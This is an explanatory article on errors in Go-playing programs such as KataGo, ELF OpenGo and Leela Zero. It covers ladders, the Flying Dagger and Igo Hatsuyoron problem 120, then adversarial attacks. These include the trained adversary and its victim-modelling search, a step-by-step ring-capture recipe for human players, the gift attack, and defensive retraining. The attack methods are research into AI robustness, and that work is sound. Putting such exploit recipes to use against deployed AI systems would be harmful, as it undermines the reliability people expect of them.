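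However, the match is weak evidence that KataGo has no such blind spots, because Shin avoided most of the fights that might have exposed them. According to Yangcheng Evening News, when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its human opponent is almost sure that it already has an answer. Strong players therefore tend to avoid these positions. In 2008, a professional facing MoGo could trust his own reading when a ladder looked broken. A professional who sees KataGo leave a group undefended now has good reason to assume the group is safe, and may never play the move that would test it.

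## Which tactical errors survived the move to neural networks?

Professionals are usually right to assume that a strong neural program has read a fight correctly. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report that ELF OpenGo, their reconstruction of DeepMind's AlphaZero, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, including Shin Jin-seo. A program that regularly mistook dead three-point shapes for living ones would have been very unlikely to achieve that result.

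The value network removed the main cause of the older errors because it needs no fixed rule about self-atari. It can learn from past games that a self-atari kills in some shapes and is a blunder in others.

A network that trains only on the final result gets little indication of where it went wrong when it loses a game by misjudging one corner. David Wu's KataGo, described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), therefore also predicts the score and who will own each point at the end, so a misjudged corner produces an error at that corner. Without these extra predictions, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength.

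The network still learns mainly from positions that occur in its training games. Wu's main run in 2019 produced 4.2 million games, so a shape that arises in one game out of ten would appear in about 420,000 of them, and one that arises in one out of 100,000 would appear in about 42. Rarity doesn't explain every remaining error, though. Networks also have trouble with ladders, which are common, because the result depends on a long sequence in which every stone matters.

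### Ladders

Most Go networks are convolutional. In a typical layer, the program recalculates the values at each point from that point and its immediate neighbours, so information travels one line per layer. In the ladder from the first section, Black chases a white stone from D4 towards the upper right corner. A white stone on Q16 would break the ladder, but that information takes about 12 layers to reach D4.

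ELF OpenGo's network had about 40 layers, enough to cover the distance, but it also had to combine the information exactly. A white stone on Q16 saves the chain, but one on Q10 makes no difference, and other stones near the path can change the result again. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are badly suited to this calculation and memorise particular situations instead.

To track how ELF OpenGo learned ladders, researchers collected 100 games with ladders from an online server for Go programs and took the decisive position from each. They added rotated and mirrored copies, then measured how often the network chose a mistaken move at different stages of training. The error rate generally fell while the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, stayed the same. It rose after each cut in the learning rate before falling again. The network still made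 mistakes late in training, and raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits reduced them but did not eliminate them.

Tian and colleagues selected these games for their ladders, so the test shows how the skill developed but not how many ordinary games ladders decide. In the games against professionals, ELF OpenGo's estimate of its own position sometimes dropped suddenly, and the researchers give ladders as an example of the weaknesses behind these drops. None of the professionals kept the resulting advantage.

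Search doesn't solve the problem because a ladder is very long, even though it has almost no side branches. Suppose a ladder lasts 40 moves, and at each move the search sends 90% of its visits to the next step. Only 0.9⁴⁰ of the visits, or about 1.5%, reach the end. That is 24 visits out of 1,600 or 95 out of 6,400. With 80% at each step, fewer than one visit is expected to get there in either case. A real search changes these shares as results come in, but until enough visits reach the end, its evaluation is mostly an average of the network's estimates for earlier positions in the ladder.

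A different kind of network can do better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared two ten-block networks they had trained on a million games by strong amateurs. One was purely convolutional, while the other included three Transformer blocks, which can pass information between any two points on the board in a single step.

The convolutional network and the mixed one were both frozen, and a small extra output was trained on each to predict whether the chased stones would escape. If the frozen part contained no usable information about ladders, the extra output could not learn much. On 166,500 test ladders, half of which ended in escape, the convolutional network was right 59% of the time and the mixed one 80%. Uncertain answers counted as wrong, so the 59% isn't directly comparable with the 50% expected from a coin toss.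 The comparison supports the view that network design is part of the problem, but both networks were small and tested without search, so it doesn't show how often a full program misplays a ladder.

### Ladder and liberty inputs in KataGo

Wu had KataGo calculate ladders outside the network. Ordinary code finds the ladders in a position and adds them to the network's input, which includes 18 board-sized grids of zeros and ones. Three of these grids mark stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, one for the current position and one for each of the previous two turns. A fourth marks the moves that catch enemy stones in a ladder.

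In the example, the grid for the current position has a 1 at D4 if the ladder works and a 0 if there is a white stone on Q16. The distant stone now changes the input at D4, so the network no longer has to carry that information across the board. It still has to learn how much the ladder matters, since capturing a stone this way may be less valuable than a large move elsewhere.

Three more grids mark stones whose chains have one, two or three liberties. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports, after discussions with Wu, that Go programs occasionally miss that one side can capture something on the next move. The known examples involve very large groups in slightly unusual situations, where an intermediate human player would easily see the capture. The grids help with this error because they put the same mark on every stone in a chain. Without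 them, a network has to add up the liberties along the whole chain, and the last liberty may be far from most of the stones.

However, the liberty grids only mark chains with one, two or three liberties. In a race of nine liberties against ten, they mark neither chain until the race is nearly over, so the network has to compute which side is ahead without them. The grids also don't prevent KataGo from misjudging groups that form a closed ring.

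Wu tested the value of such inputs by training a version without them for about two days. This version also lacked two small shortcuts for ending finished games. Its Elo rating was 1,168, against 1,329 for the full version, so the full version would be expected to win about 72% of games between them. Wu removed all these features at once, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the ladder inputs.

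Wang and colleagues consider the ladder problem solved in KataGo, but sunshower, a contributor to a Go forum, reported an exception. In one ladder, KataGo's highest-rated 40-block network at the time still recommended a game-losing move after more than 500,000 visits, while an older KataGo network handled the position correctly. This single case suggests that further training can bring back an error that an earlier network had avoided.

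### The Flying Dagger

Programs have similar gaps in some openings. The best-known example is Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, an extremely complicated joseki that can follow a corner invasion. In some variations, a player has to find an unusual move to avoid falling behind. In *Flying dagger tesujis*, Wu (writing as lightvector, 2021) described some of these lines as very difficult, or outright blind spots, for programs that had trained without help.

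Self-play can perpetuate such a gap. As long as the search misses the necessary move, the side that needs it appears to be losing, so the program avoids the variation when playing that side in later games. It then has few chances to learn that the move works, even over millions of games.

To fix this, Wu started some training games from positions inside these variations. KataGo plays both sides from there and learns from the results, as in ordinary self-play. Some positions also come with a "hint", a possibly good move that the search must examine more deeply than it otherwise would. Nobody has to know the right evaluation beforehand, because KataGo also learns from the results when a hinted move is bad.

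According to KataGo's release notes, *Experimental Neural Nets*, between 5% and 10% of the training data used outside positions in this way. The notes claim a hoped-for improvement in the Flying Dagger but say the new networks may be slightly weaker in pure self-play, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that seldom come up there.

The ratings from KataGo's training history fit this warning. The 40-block network was rated 1,687 before the experiments with outside data began. Its ratings over the next four weeks were 1,698, 1,680 and 1,690. These ratings can't show whether the network plays the Flying Dagger better, because the Flying Dagger doesn't come up in most test games.

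Wang and colleagues write that by 2023, extra training on a large collection of variations had solved the problem in KataGo, but other programs still played some lines poorly. The KataGo project later also used seeded positions to counter deliberate attacks.

Extremely specialised training can damage the rest of a program's play. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a network from October 2023 that trained for a few months on only 9×9 positions, including many that the main networks had badly misjudged. It is probably one of the strongest KataGo networks at that size, but according to the same page, it will no longer evaluate other sizes accurately.

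### A simple plan that allows no mistakes

A position can also be easy for people and hard for KataGo without complicated tactics. Wang and colleagues built one by hand in which Black is to move and has several columns of stones with gaps between them. If Black connects all the columns, they surround a large white group on the right, and Black captures it and wins.

White can try to prevent this by playing in a gap, but each gap has two empty points, so when White takes one, Black takes the other and connects the columns. If White plays elsewhere, Black can close a gap immediately. Black therefore wins just by answering every threat to disconnect the columns.

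When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues think this is because Black has to follow the plan through a long series of moves without a mistake. If Black ignores one threat, White can fill the second point of the gap and break through.

The 40% could come from occasional mistakes. If Black has to answer ten threats and gets each one right 95% of the time, it survives all ten in about 60% of games (0.95¹⁰). White, also played by KataGo, may have missed some chances to punish Black's errors. A person, by contrast, would notice that the gaps all work the same way and apply the same rule every time instead of recalculating the danger at each threat.

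Such a position is very unlikely to arise in a real game, so the result is weak evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength. But it shows that this kind of error can occur without hidden tactics or a rare shape with a counterintuitive answer.

### Problem 120

The last problem, at the other extreme, is one that strong humans have studied for years. It is the 120th problem in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, and many players consider it the hardest ever composed. Its main line contains a hanezeki, a rare and counterintuitive kind of seki, and huge races that a single liberty can decide. An early choice can affect the result 100 moves later.

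In its account of KataGo's work on Igo Hatsuyōron problem 120, Jane Street reports that all earlier programs, including KataGo's June 2019 version, failed almost completely and missed many of the key moves. *Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019)*, a page on a website about the problem, suggests why. Neural networks have difficulty with large capturing races, and their training has probably never included such a large hanezeki. A program also can't revise its network during a game, so even after it reads out a surprising tactic, the network still evaluates similar positions the same way.

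A human student would also do badly at first but, unlike the program, would remember what the early attempts had taught. To give KataGo the chance to learn, Wu trained it on the problem for a week with 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the games started from the problem, and the other 30% were ordinary games, which kept the program from forgetting how to play normally. About one in six of the problem games began at the original position, and the rest began partway through earlier human solutions or KataGo's own preferred lines.

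Wu changed what counted as a win without supplying the best moves or the correct evaluations. Solving a composed problem means finding the best possible score, but a self-play program may choose moves that win by only half a point. He therefore set the komi of each game close to the value that KataGo currently estimated as fair, so that one or two points could decide the winner.

KataGo repeatedly found and abandoned known human variations during that week. It rediscovered one of the strangest moves, a guzumi, which is a clumsy-looking shape that happens to work, only in the last few days. By the end, it reacted to differences of a single liberty in the main fights and confirmed most of the surprising tactics people had found. It also proposed three new moves. Black won by three points in the best human line, but KataGo estimated that White would win by one or two with these moves.

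The trained network still made some estimates that were far too confident or not confident enough, and in some lines it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move.

In *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, Friday9i, an amateur 1 dan, announced the result of a longer attempt, which took 11 months of further training with help from Wu and from Thomas Redecker, an expert on the problem. *Igo Hatsuyôron 120* reports that, as of February 2022, the main line had 205 moves and White won by one point. KataGo found this line in less than four months and kept to it for the remaining seven, although the trainers took several steps to make it explore alternatives.

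This stability is good evidence, and the result agrees with Wu's earlier estimate, but it isn't a proof. Both results come from versions of the same program, and if all of them missed a good move, the line would stay the same. The website therefore calls the problem only "potentially" solved.

There is also direct evidence that the network's knowledge was narrow. *Igo Hatsuyôron 120 (2021)* examines a sequence that begins with the usual moves in a different order. KataGo had apparently seen little of it in training, because the original order is better for White. In one series of self-play games from this sequence, about half contained mistakes, and more visits didn't reliably reduce them. The writer had to find the errors by hand, much as people had done before programs could help.

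### Races, seki and nakade in current programs

The clearest recent evidence about nakade and related shapes comes from a much smaller network. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined a program whose five-block network had learned from 2.5 million games, all starting from life-and-death problems. In one test problem, Black lives through two ishi-no-shita (under-the-stones) sequences. After one of Black's correct moves, the network rated White's position at 0.99, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win).

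In another problem, White has to sacrifice three stones in the corner. The policy network gave the correct first move a probability of 11%, the second highest on the board, but the value network rated Black's position after that move at 0.99. The search kept examining the move anyway, and Black's rating eventually fell to −0.95, close to the correct result. The program solved both problems.

Shih and colleagues suggest that the value network went wrong because patterns such as ishi-no-shita were too rare in its training. This explanation fits the other cases, but the researchers didn't test it by adding more examples. KataGo may not make the same errors, because its networks are far larger and learn from whole games.

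KataGo still misses tactics in sharp fights. KataGo's *8x8 Highlights and Discoveries*, a commentary on openings for that small board, describes a corner battle where a shortage of liberties becomes important later. According to this commentary, KataGo can still misjudge some branches after millions of visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found another error, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

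The October 2025 release notes in NewReleases' *lightvector/KataGo v1.16.4* describe an improvement for people who analyse games with KataGo. If a user follows a variation until KataGo finds a good move it had missed, then goes back to an earlier position, the search is now much more likely to find the same tactic there. This addresses the problem Baudiš had with Pachi, which had to solve the same race again after every irrelevant move elsewhere. The change doesn't help KataGo find the tactic the first time.

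How often current programs misjudge a race, a seki or a nakade can't be estimated from these cases. Users and developers report errors because they are striking, and nobody counts the similar positions that a program gets right. Huang and Müller scored Monte Carlo programs on fixed sets of positions, but no comparable measurement for a 2025 or 2026 engine turned up, although one may exist. Their 9×9 positions also can't test the largest fights, which don't fit on a small board. KataGo's training site announced two strong new networks in March and April 2026. An error found in an older network may be gone from these, and a newer network may make errors that older ones didn't, as with sunshower's ladder.

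## How can a ring-shaped group deceive a superhuman program?

One error in neural programs has been measured much better than the others because researchers trained a program to induce it. Wang and colleagues published the first version of their attack on KataGo in November 2022. By 2023, their attacking program won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at settings well beyond human strength. It won by capturing cyclic groups, which are connected groups whose stones form a closed ring around other stones. Most of these games were against the strongest well-tested KataGo network of 2022, and the project has released many networks since.

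### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat one KataGo network, the victim. The victim stayed fixed, whereas in self-play both sides learn. The adversary could run the victim's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of KataGo can, but it could not see the numbers inside the network. It learned only from its own turns, so that it would exploit the victim rather than imitate it.

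The adversary also needs a different kind of search. Ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent chooses moves by the same standards as the program itself. The adversary looks for moves that this particular victim answers badly, so its search treats the two sides differently:

- On its own turns, it uses the usual score, based on its own policy and value networks.
- On the victim's turns, it runs the victim's policy network and picks a reply at random, according to the probabilities that the network gives.

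Suppose a move threatens to capture 30 of the victim's stones, and only one reply saves them. If the victim's policy network gives that reply a probability of 2%, the adversary's search follows it in about one simulation out of 50, so the search rates the threat highly. The adversary can then learn to play moves that a competent human would refute at once. An ordinary search would soon find the reply and turn to other moves.

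This method treats the victim as if it never searched. A more accurate version repeats the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns, but that multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. The researchers used the simpler version for training and most tests, with 600 visits a move. They also studied five games in which the adversary had a winning position against a victim with a million visits but let the victim escape. The more accurate version found the winning move in all five, although in one it had to simulate the victim with 100,000 visits.

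The adversary's network had six blocks, compared with 40 in the victim's, and started with random values. At first it would have lost almost every game to the full victim. It could still learn something from these losses, because it also had to predict the score and the owner of each point, as KataGo does. But Wang and colleagues made the task easier by training it against increasingly difficult victims. The first was an early KataGo network without search. Whenever the adversary won more than half of its games, it moved on to a later network, until it reached the strongest one. The researchers then raised the victim's search in steps, from one visit to 131,072, and required a 75% win rate at nearly every step.

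### From passing to rings

The first adversary they trained used a much simpler trick. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, dead stones stay on the board and count unless captured. The adversary left a few stones inside KataGo's territory. When KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too and won on the count. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but in only 15% once KataGo used eight visits a move.

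Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding the victim to pass while it had a legal move outside its own secure territory, then trained a new adversary against the patched victim. In the discussion below *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, a team member recalls that they doubted the new adversary would ever succeed and considered cancelling the run. They let it continue because they had idle hardware, and the adversary's win rate jumped a few days later.

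The ring attack developed gradually. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating victims that played without search by running their large groups out of liberties amid ko fights and stones in atari. The victim often made the decisive mistake by filling one of its last two liberties to connect two groups. Most of these groups weren't rings, and the method almost never worked against victims that searched with 4,096 visits. Rings became the main method at around 270 million steps. The adversary beat searching victims consistently only towards the end of its 545 million steps, when it had learned to set up captures more moves ahead.

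### The attack on the board

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post from February 2023, turns the attack into a recipe for human players:

1. Build a small group in an area that the program controls, with barely enough room to live.
2. Let the program surround it. The surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. Surround the ring loosely from outside, so that it can't connect to anything else.
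4. Fill the ring's liberties while the program plays elsewhere.

A constructed position shows what is at stake in the last step. The victim has Black:

- Black has a ring of 18 stones, on every point along the sides of the rectangle with corners at B3, G3, G7 and B7.
- Inside it, White has eight stones on C4, C5, C6, D4, D6, E4, E5 and E6, with an eye at D5.
- Safe white stones enclose the ring from outside and leave it four outside liberties, H3, H4, H5 and H6.

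The empty points F4, F5 and F6 are liberties of both groups. The ring has seven liberties in all and the inner white group has four, so Black seems far ahead.

But White has an eye and Black doesn't. Black can play at D5 only after filling F4, F5 and F6, which are Black's own liberties too. That makes four moves to capture the inner group. White also needs four moves, because the outside liberties are the only ones left by the time Black has filled the shared ones. Whoever moves first therefore wins:

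- **White first:** White H3, Black F4, White H4, Black F5, White H5, Black F6, White H6. White captures the ring and the three stones Black has added, 21 in all.
- **Black first:** Black F4, White H3, Black F5, White H4, Black F6, White H5, Black D5. Black captures eight stones and has plenty of room for two eyes.

A player who knows how eyes affect a race gets this result by adding two small numbers. If it is Black's turn, Black must start the race at once. A program that misjudges the ring as safe plays elsewhere, and White wins the race by one move.

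Real games are messier but follow the same course. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes one that the adversary won by 83.5 points against a victim using 1,600 visits a move. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur 6 dan on the research team, analysed the game. The adversary, playing White, began so badly that by move 9 the victim estimated its own chances at above 90%. At move 20 the adversary started to build a small group in the upper left that looked dead by ordinary standards. It played its other stones low, near the edges, which left the centre to the victim. At move 74 it began to use the "dead" stones in an encirclement that took more than 100 moves to complete. Until move 189 the victim could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. According to Pelrine, someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving moves.

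For most of such a game, the victim typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In another game, in which the victim searched with 4,096 visits, its estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. It swung three more times before the adversary captured the ring at move 273. A ko fight accounts for some of these swings, but the adversary's estimate changed much more slowly over the same moves.

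### How often it worked

| Victim's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None (patched victim) | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| 1 million visits | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| 10 million visits | 36 of 50 (72%) |

The patch that restricted passing makes little difference. Without search, the adversary also won all 1,000 games against the original victim. At 4,096 visits, it won 95.7% of games against the patched victim.

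Wang and colleagues estimate that this network becomes superhuman at about 128 visits. Ten million visits would take more than an hour a move on a powerful home computer. The last two rows are based on few games, and with sampling error alone, the true figure for ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. The ten-million-visit victim also split its search among 1,024 parallel threads, which makes a program somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits on one thread. Still, on any reasonable reading of these figures, the attack works at match settings.

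The adversary's training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, a graphics processor for data centres. This is about 14% of the estimate for the victim, and that estimate is a minimum. A version that had used only 7.6% already won 94% of its games against the patched victim at 4,096 visits. The difference in training games is larger, with about one million for the adversary and 57 million for KataGo. Much of the adversary's computing time went on running the victim's search.

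The adversary beats KataGo but is a weak Go player overall. Wang and colleagues put it on the KGS server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, near beginner level. Tony Wang, the first author and a novice at Go, beat it by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black. In these games the adversary still predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, so it may have played slightly below its best. The researchers doubt that this explains much of its weakness, since it also did badly against some early KataGo networks.

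As the adversary turned to capturing very large groups, its win rate against one of those early networks fell. Pelrine's analysis suggests that this weak network was no better at detecting the danger. Like a human beginner, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them happened to save the group.

Even the games that the strong victim won against the adversary show little understanding of the ring. Pelrine examined ten of them, and in each one the victim had formed a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured it immediately or on its next turn but didn't, in some cases because its search assumed that the victim wouldn't defend. In the other six, the victim broke through the encirclement, mostly with moves that also made sense for finishing a game it was winning. A simple win rate therefore probably understates how often KataGo misjudges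 the ring.

The attack won games only on boards of at least 12×12, the smallest size on which the adversary managed to set up the ring.

### How much search finds the danger

To study search separately from the rest of the game, Pelrine took ten games that the victim had lost at 1,600 visits a move and found its last chance to win in each. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits in these positions:

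| Visits | Positions with a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

These positions came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final version set deeper traps. In its wins over the ten-million-visit victim, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the victim's last chance, against 6.4 in the earlier version's wins. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games in which the final version had beaten a victim with a million visits. Even with a billion visits per position, KataGo chose a losing move in all five. These positions are harder than typical ones because they came from games that KataGo had already lost despite a large search.

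A program can misjudge a race of eight moves even after a billion visits. Part of the reason, according to the programmer Bram Cohen in *The weakness of AI Go programs*, is that a person adds up the liberties, since the order in which the players fill them mostly doesn't matter, but a search has to work through the orders. In the constructed race, White can fill four outside liberties in 24 orders and Black can fill three shared ones in 6. That makes 144 versions of the race, unless the program recognises that they lead to the same positions, and moves elsewhere on the board can add more.

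The value network adds to the difficulty because its estimate changes only along lines that continue almost to the capture, as with MoGo's playouts in nakade. Nothing therefore leads the search to concentrate on the ring.

### People who learned the attack

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then used the method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the server. *Human games* notes that he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it when he gave it three, five and nine handicap stones, although a human professional given nine stones would be practically certain to beat any opponent.

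The program badly misread the fight in the nine-stone game. Its stones formed a ring around Pelrine's inner group from the start. By move 141 he had enclosed the ring, but his wall had so many weaknesses that the program could easily have lived inside it or captured key stones. It did neither, and resigned after he captured the ring at move 227.

Pelrine also beat KataGo at 100,000 visits, when it was running a newer network that should have been at least as strong as the adversary's original victim. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when its stones could no longer escape.

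Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo make the same error as KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but top professionals almost never beat either program, and the adversary plays like a near-beginner. It also predicted their moves with KataGo's network rather than their own. Pelrine did much better against Leela Zero, winning one game at 100,000 visits and six out of nine at 4,096, so the adversary's low rate is poor evidence that Leela Zero resists the attack.

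An experienced player in the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* suggests why people adapt better than the adversary program. The adversary has memorised what its victim is likely to do, and even in a won position it often makes mistakes that this victim won't punish. A different program may find the refutation by chance, without detecting any danger. Human attackers usually remove such chances once they are winning.

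Other people have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. Wu tested ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and MiniGo on chosen positions and found that all three badly misjudged rings. According to Scientific American, Adam Gleave, another member of the team, has wrestled with whether it still makes sense to call such programs superhuman.

### Counting the same liberties twice

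Wu gives the most detailed explanation. Since each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points, a simple way to count a chain's liberties is to pass running totals from stone to stone. Suppose three stones in a row have one, two and three liberties. At the middle stone, the network adds the one from the left and the three from the right to that stone's own two, and gets the correct total of six.

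This works on any chain that branches but never forms a loop, because each report can arrive by only one route. In a ring, a report comes back to where it began. In the constructed position, a report that starts at G5 returns there after 18 steps, having collected all seven liberties. Nothing in it records where it started, so the liberties at G5 are added again and the report continues around the ring. After a second lap the total is 14, and if Black really had that many liberties, it could ignore White for several moves.

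Wu describes this as a confusion between two definitions of a chain's liberties that almost always agree. The correct one counts each empty point next to the chain once. The other adds up the liberties of each stone in turn and subtracts for points such as F4 that touch the chain from two sides. It is easier to compute because it doesn't require a record of the stones already counted. Programmers make the same mistake when their code follows connections from point to point without marking the points it has visited.

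Small rings, such as White's eight stones around D5, should cause no trouble because they are extremely common and a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for another reason probably arise in fewer than one game in 1,000. Self-play therefore does little to train the network in the harder method, and as with MoGo and nakade, both sides of a self-play game share the error.

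The best evidence for this explanation comes from edited positions. When Wu broke the ring with a diagonal cut that still kept the inner group enclosed, the misjudgement disappeared across many positions, whether most of the ring's liberties were outside or shared with the inner group. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objects that repeated counting can't be the full explanation, because KataGo solves other problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu's result also answers this objection, since those problems contain no large ring.

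But nobody has found the faulty count inside the network. Wu was more than 70% confident of the general account, in which a convolutional network trains on too few rings to learn them, but allowed that the details might be wrong. One detail fits badly with Pelrine's analysis, which suggests that the network also misjudges rings with one stone missing. Information passed only along connected stones could not travel all the way around such a ring. To cover these cases, the explanation would have to assume that the network treats stones that can easily connect as already connected.

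KataGo's liberty inputs don't rule out repeated counting, because they mark a chain only when it has three or fewer liberties. In the constructed race, Black has already lost with seven liberties if White moves first. Repeated counting would produce a high estimate that collapses near the end. The games show this pattern, but other explanations would also account for it.

### A test of safety that fails on unusual groups

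A second possibility is that the network doesn't count liberties in these fights and relies on features that usually indicate that a group is safe. In ordinary games, a large group around a small, weak enemy group is nearly always safe, because it can capture the stones inside and make eyes there. Cohen similarly says that the position looks good at a glance, so the program keeps playing elsewhere.

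If this is right, programs should also misjudge large groups that don't form rings, and to some extent they do. The adversary's method at 220 million steps worked mostly on such groups, and KataGo has missed captures of very large groups in other positions. But a modest amount of search stopped that earlier method, and Wu's edited positions kept a surrounded group inside a large one without causing the error. Size and surroundings may make a group harder to judge, but closing the ring makes the error much worse.

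Strange play alone doesn't explain the deception either. Wang and colleagues wrote simple programs that played random moves near the edge, laid stones in a spiral or mirrored the victim's moves. None of them had much success against the patched victim, even when it played without search.

The two explanations differ most clearly over network design. If the error comes from passing information between neighbouring points, a network that doesn't work this way should be less likely to make it. An early test with convolutional layers that covered larger areas didn't help, but the researchers had trained those networks on old KataGo games instead of fresh self-play. Tseng and colleagues later ran a better test, using a transformer instead of convolution. Their program reached professional strength through self-play, but a new adversary still beat it with ring attacks, winning 78% of games according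 to Scientific American.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause and suspect self-play. A program that only plays an equal with the same habits may learn a way of judging whether a group is safe that works in those games but fails on rings. The transformer result shows that rings can defeat a program without convolution, but not that both designs make the same mistake, since each could have learned its own faulty shortcut from the same shortage of examples. Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better, and the part of his explanation that concerns scarce data is consistent with the result.

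### The difference at layer 26

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. They made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The change hardly affected the score and left the best moves and the life or death of every group the same. A network that evaluated these groups correctly would give both positions nearly the same value, but several KataGo networks gave very different values.

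They then compared the numbers that the victim's network computed for each pair. In layer 26, out of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels (board-sized grids of values) differed across the entire board. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the victim with a later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions. These channels stood out less when the ring was alive anyway, and not at all in a control pair where the ring was already broken in both positions.

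This identifies a layer that responds to rings, but not what the network computes there. Differences between the victim and the later network were already growing around layer 21, so the researchers caution that the error may not begin at layer 26. They also had only a handful of positions. A late response would fit repeated counting, since information needs many layers to travel around a large ring. It would also fit a general test of safety, because a network could plausibly combine its evidence about a group in its late layers.

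Two experiments could separate these accounts. The first would compare rings of different lengths. If reports circulate around the ring, the difference should appear in later layers for longer rings, but there is no particular reason to expect this if the program tests for general appearance. The second would change the values in the suspect channels to see whether they cause the misjudgement or only accompany it. Wang and colleagues propose the channels as a target for such interventions but did not carry one out.

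## Can such an error be trained away?

David Wu tried to fix the ring error before there was an agreed explanation for it. Large rings are very rare in self-play, so the obvious remedy was to give KataGo more of them. In December 2022 the project began starting some training games from hand-written ring positions based on the adversary's strategy. KataGo plays both sides from there, as it does in the seeded openings, and learns from which group survives.

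Tseng and colleagues put the share of these seeded games at 0.08%. Go players on the internet then found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and Wu added those as well, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The defended networks stopped losing to the original adversary, but in 2023 Wu told players only that KataGo should now be "partially resistant" to cyclic groups.

### The attacker trains again

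A fixed adversary is an easy test because the network has trained on positions much like the ones the adversary creates. Wang and colleagues therefore resumed the adversary's training against a seeded network from May 2023, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much ring training.

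| KataGo network | Attack | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The 27% figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's collection of games. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks on the December network to KataGo's training. The next adversary still succeeded with a ring that was oblong and larger than the original.

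The December and May networks faced different ring adversaries, so these figures don't show that KataGo got worse between those months. Tseng and colleagues made both adversaries by further training the one that had attacked the May 2023 network, and the second may have learned a better attack. The seeding was of some use, since the undefended network lost 82% of its games at a million visits, while the May 2024 network lost 56% with about a fifteenth of that search. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the extra training may narrow the range of attacks that work. But an attacker still needed only about 8% of the computing used for the defence.

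### The gift attack

The gift attack in the table does not involve rings. Tseng and colleagues found it by taking an early version of the adversary, which had not yet learned to make rings, and training it against the December 2023 network, hoping that this starting point would encourage it to explore. Using 6% of the computation that went into training its victim, the adversary learned to make KataGo give away two stones and bring a dead group back to life.

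A constructed position shows how this can happen. The victim has White:

- Black has a group on A2, A4, B2, B3 and B4, with one eye at A3.
- White has a stone on B1 and safe stones on A5, B5, C2, C3, C4 and D1.
- A1 and C1 are empty.

Black's group is dead. The only place for a second eye is around A1, and the stone on B1 spoils it. If Black plays A1, the group has one liberty left and White captures it by playing A3. Black can't play C1 at all, because a stone there would have no liberty. White can safely ignore the whole corner, but suppose that White plays there anyway:

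1. White plays A1. This is the gift. It puts Black in atari, but it also leaves the two white stones with a single liberty at C1.
2. Black plays C1 and captures both stones.
3. White wants to play B1, which would capture the stone on C1 and spoil the eye again. But the board would then be exactly as it was before White's first move, and the rules forbid that.
4. White has to play elsewhere. Black plays B1 and lives with eyes at A1 and A3.

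White's only chance at the third step is to make a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer. That exchange changes the board, so White may then play B1.

The recapture was illegal in these games because they used positional superko, which forbids any move that repeats an earlier arrangement of stones. Situational superko forbids a repetition only if the same player is to move. It would allow the recapture, because White was to move the first time and Black would be to move the second time. White would still gain nothing, since the corner would be unchanged and White would have wasted a turn.

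KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network has an input that marks the moves they forbid. In the constructed position, however, that input would mark B1 only after White had given the stones away, and the network has to predict the ban one turn earlier.

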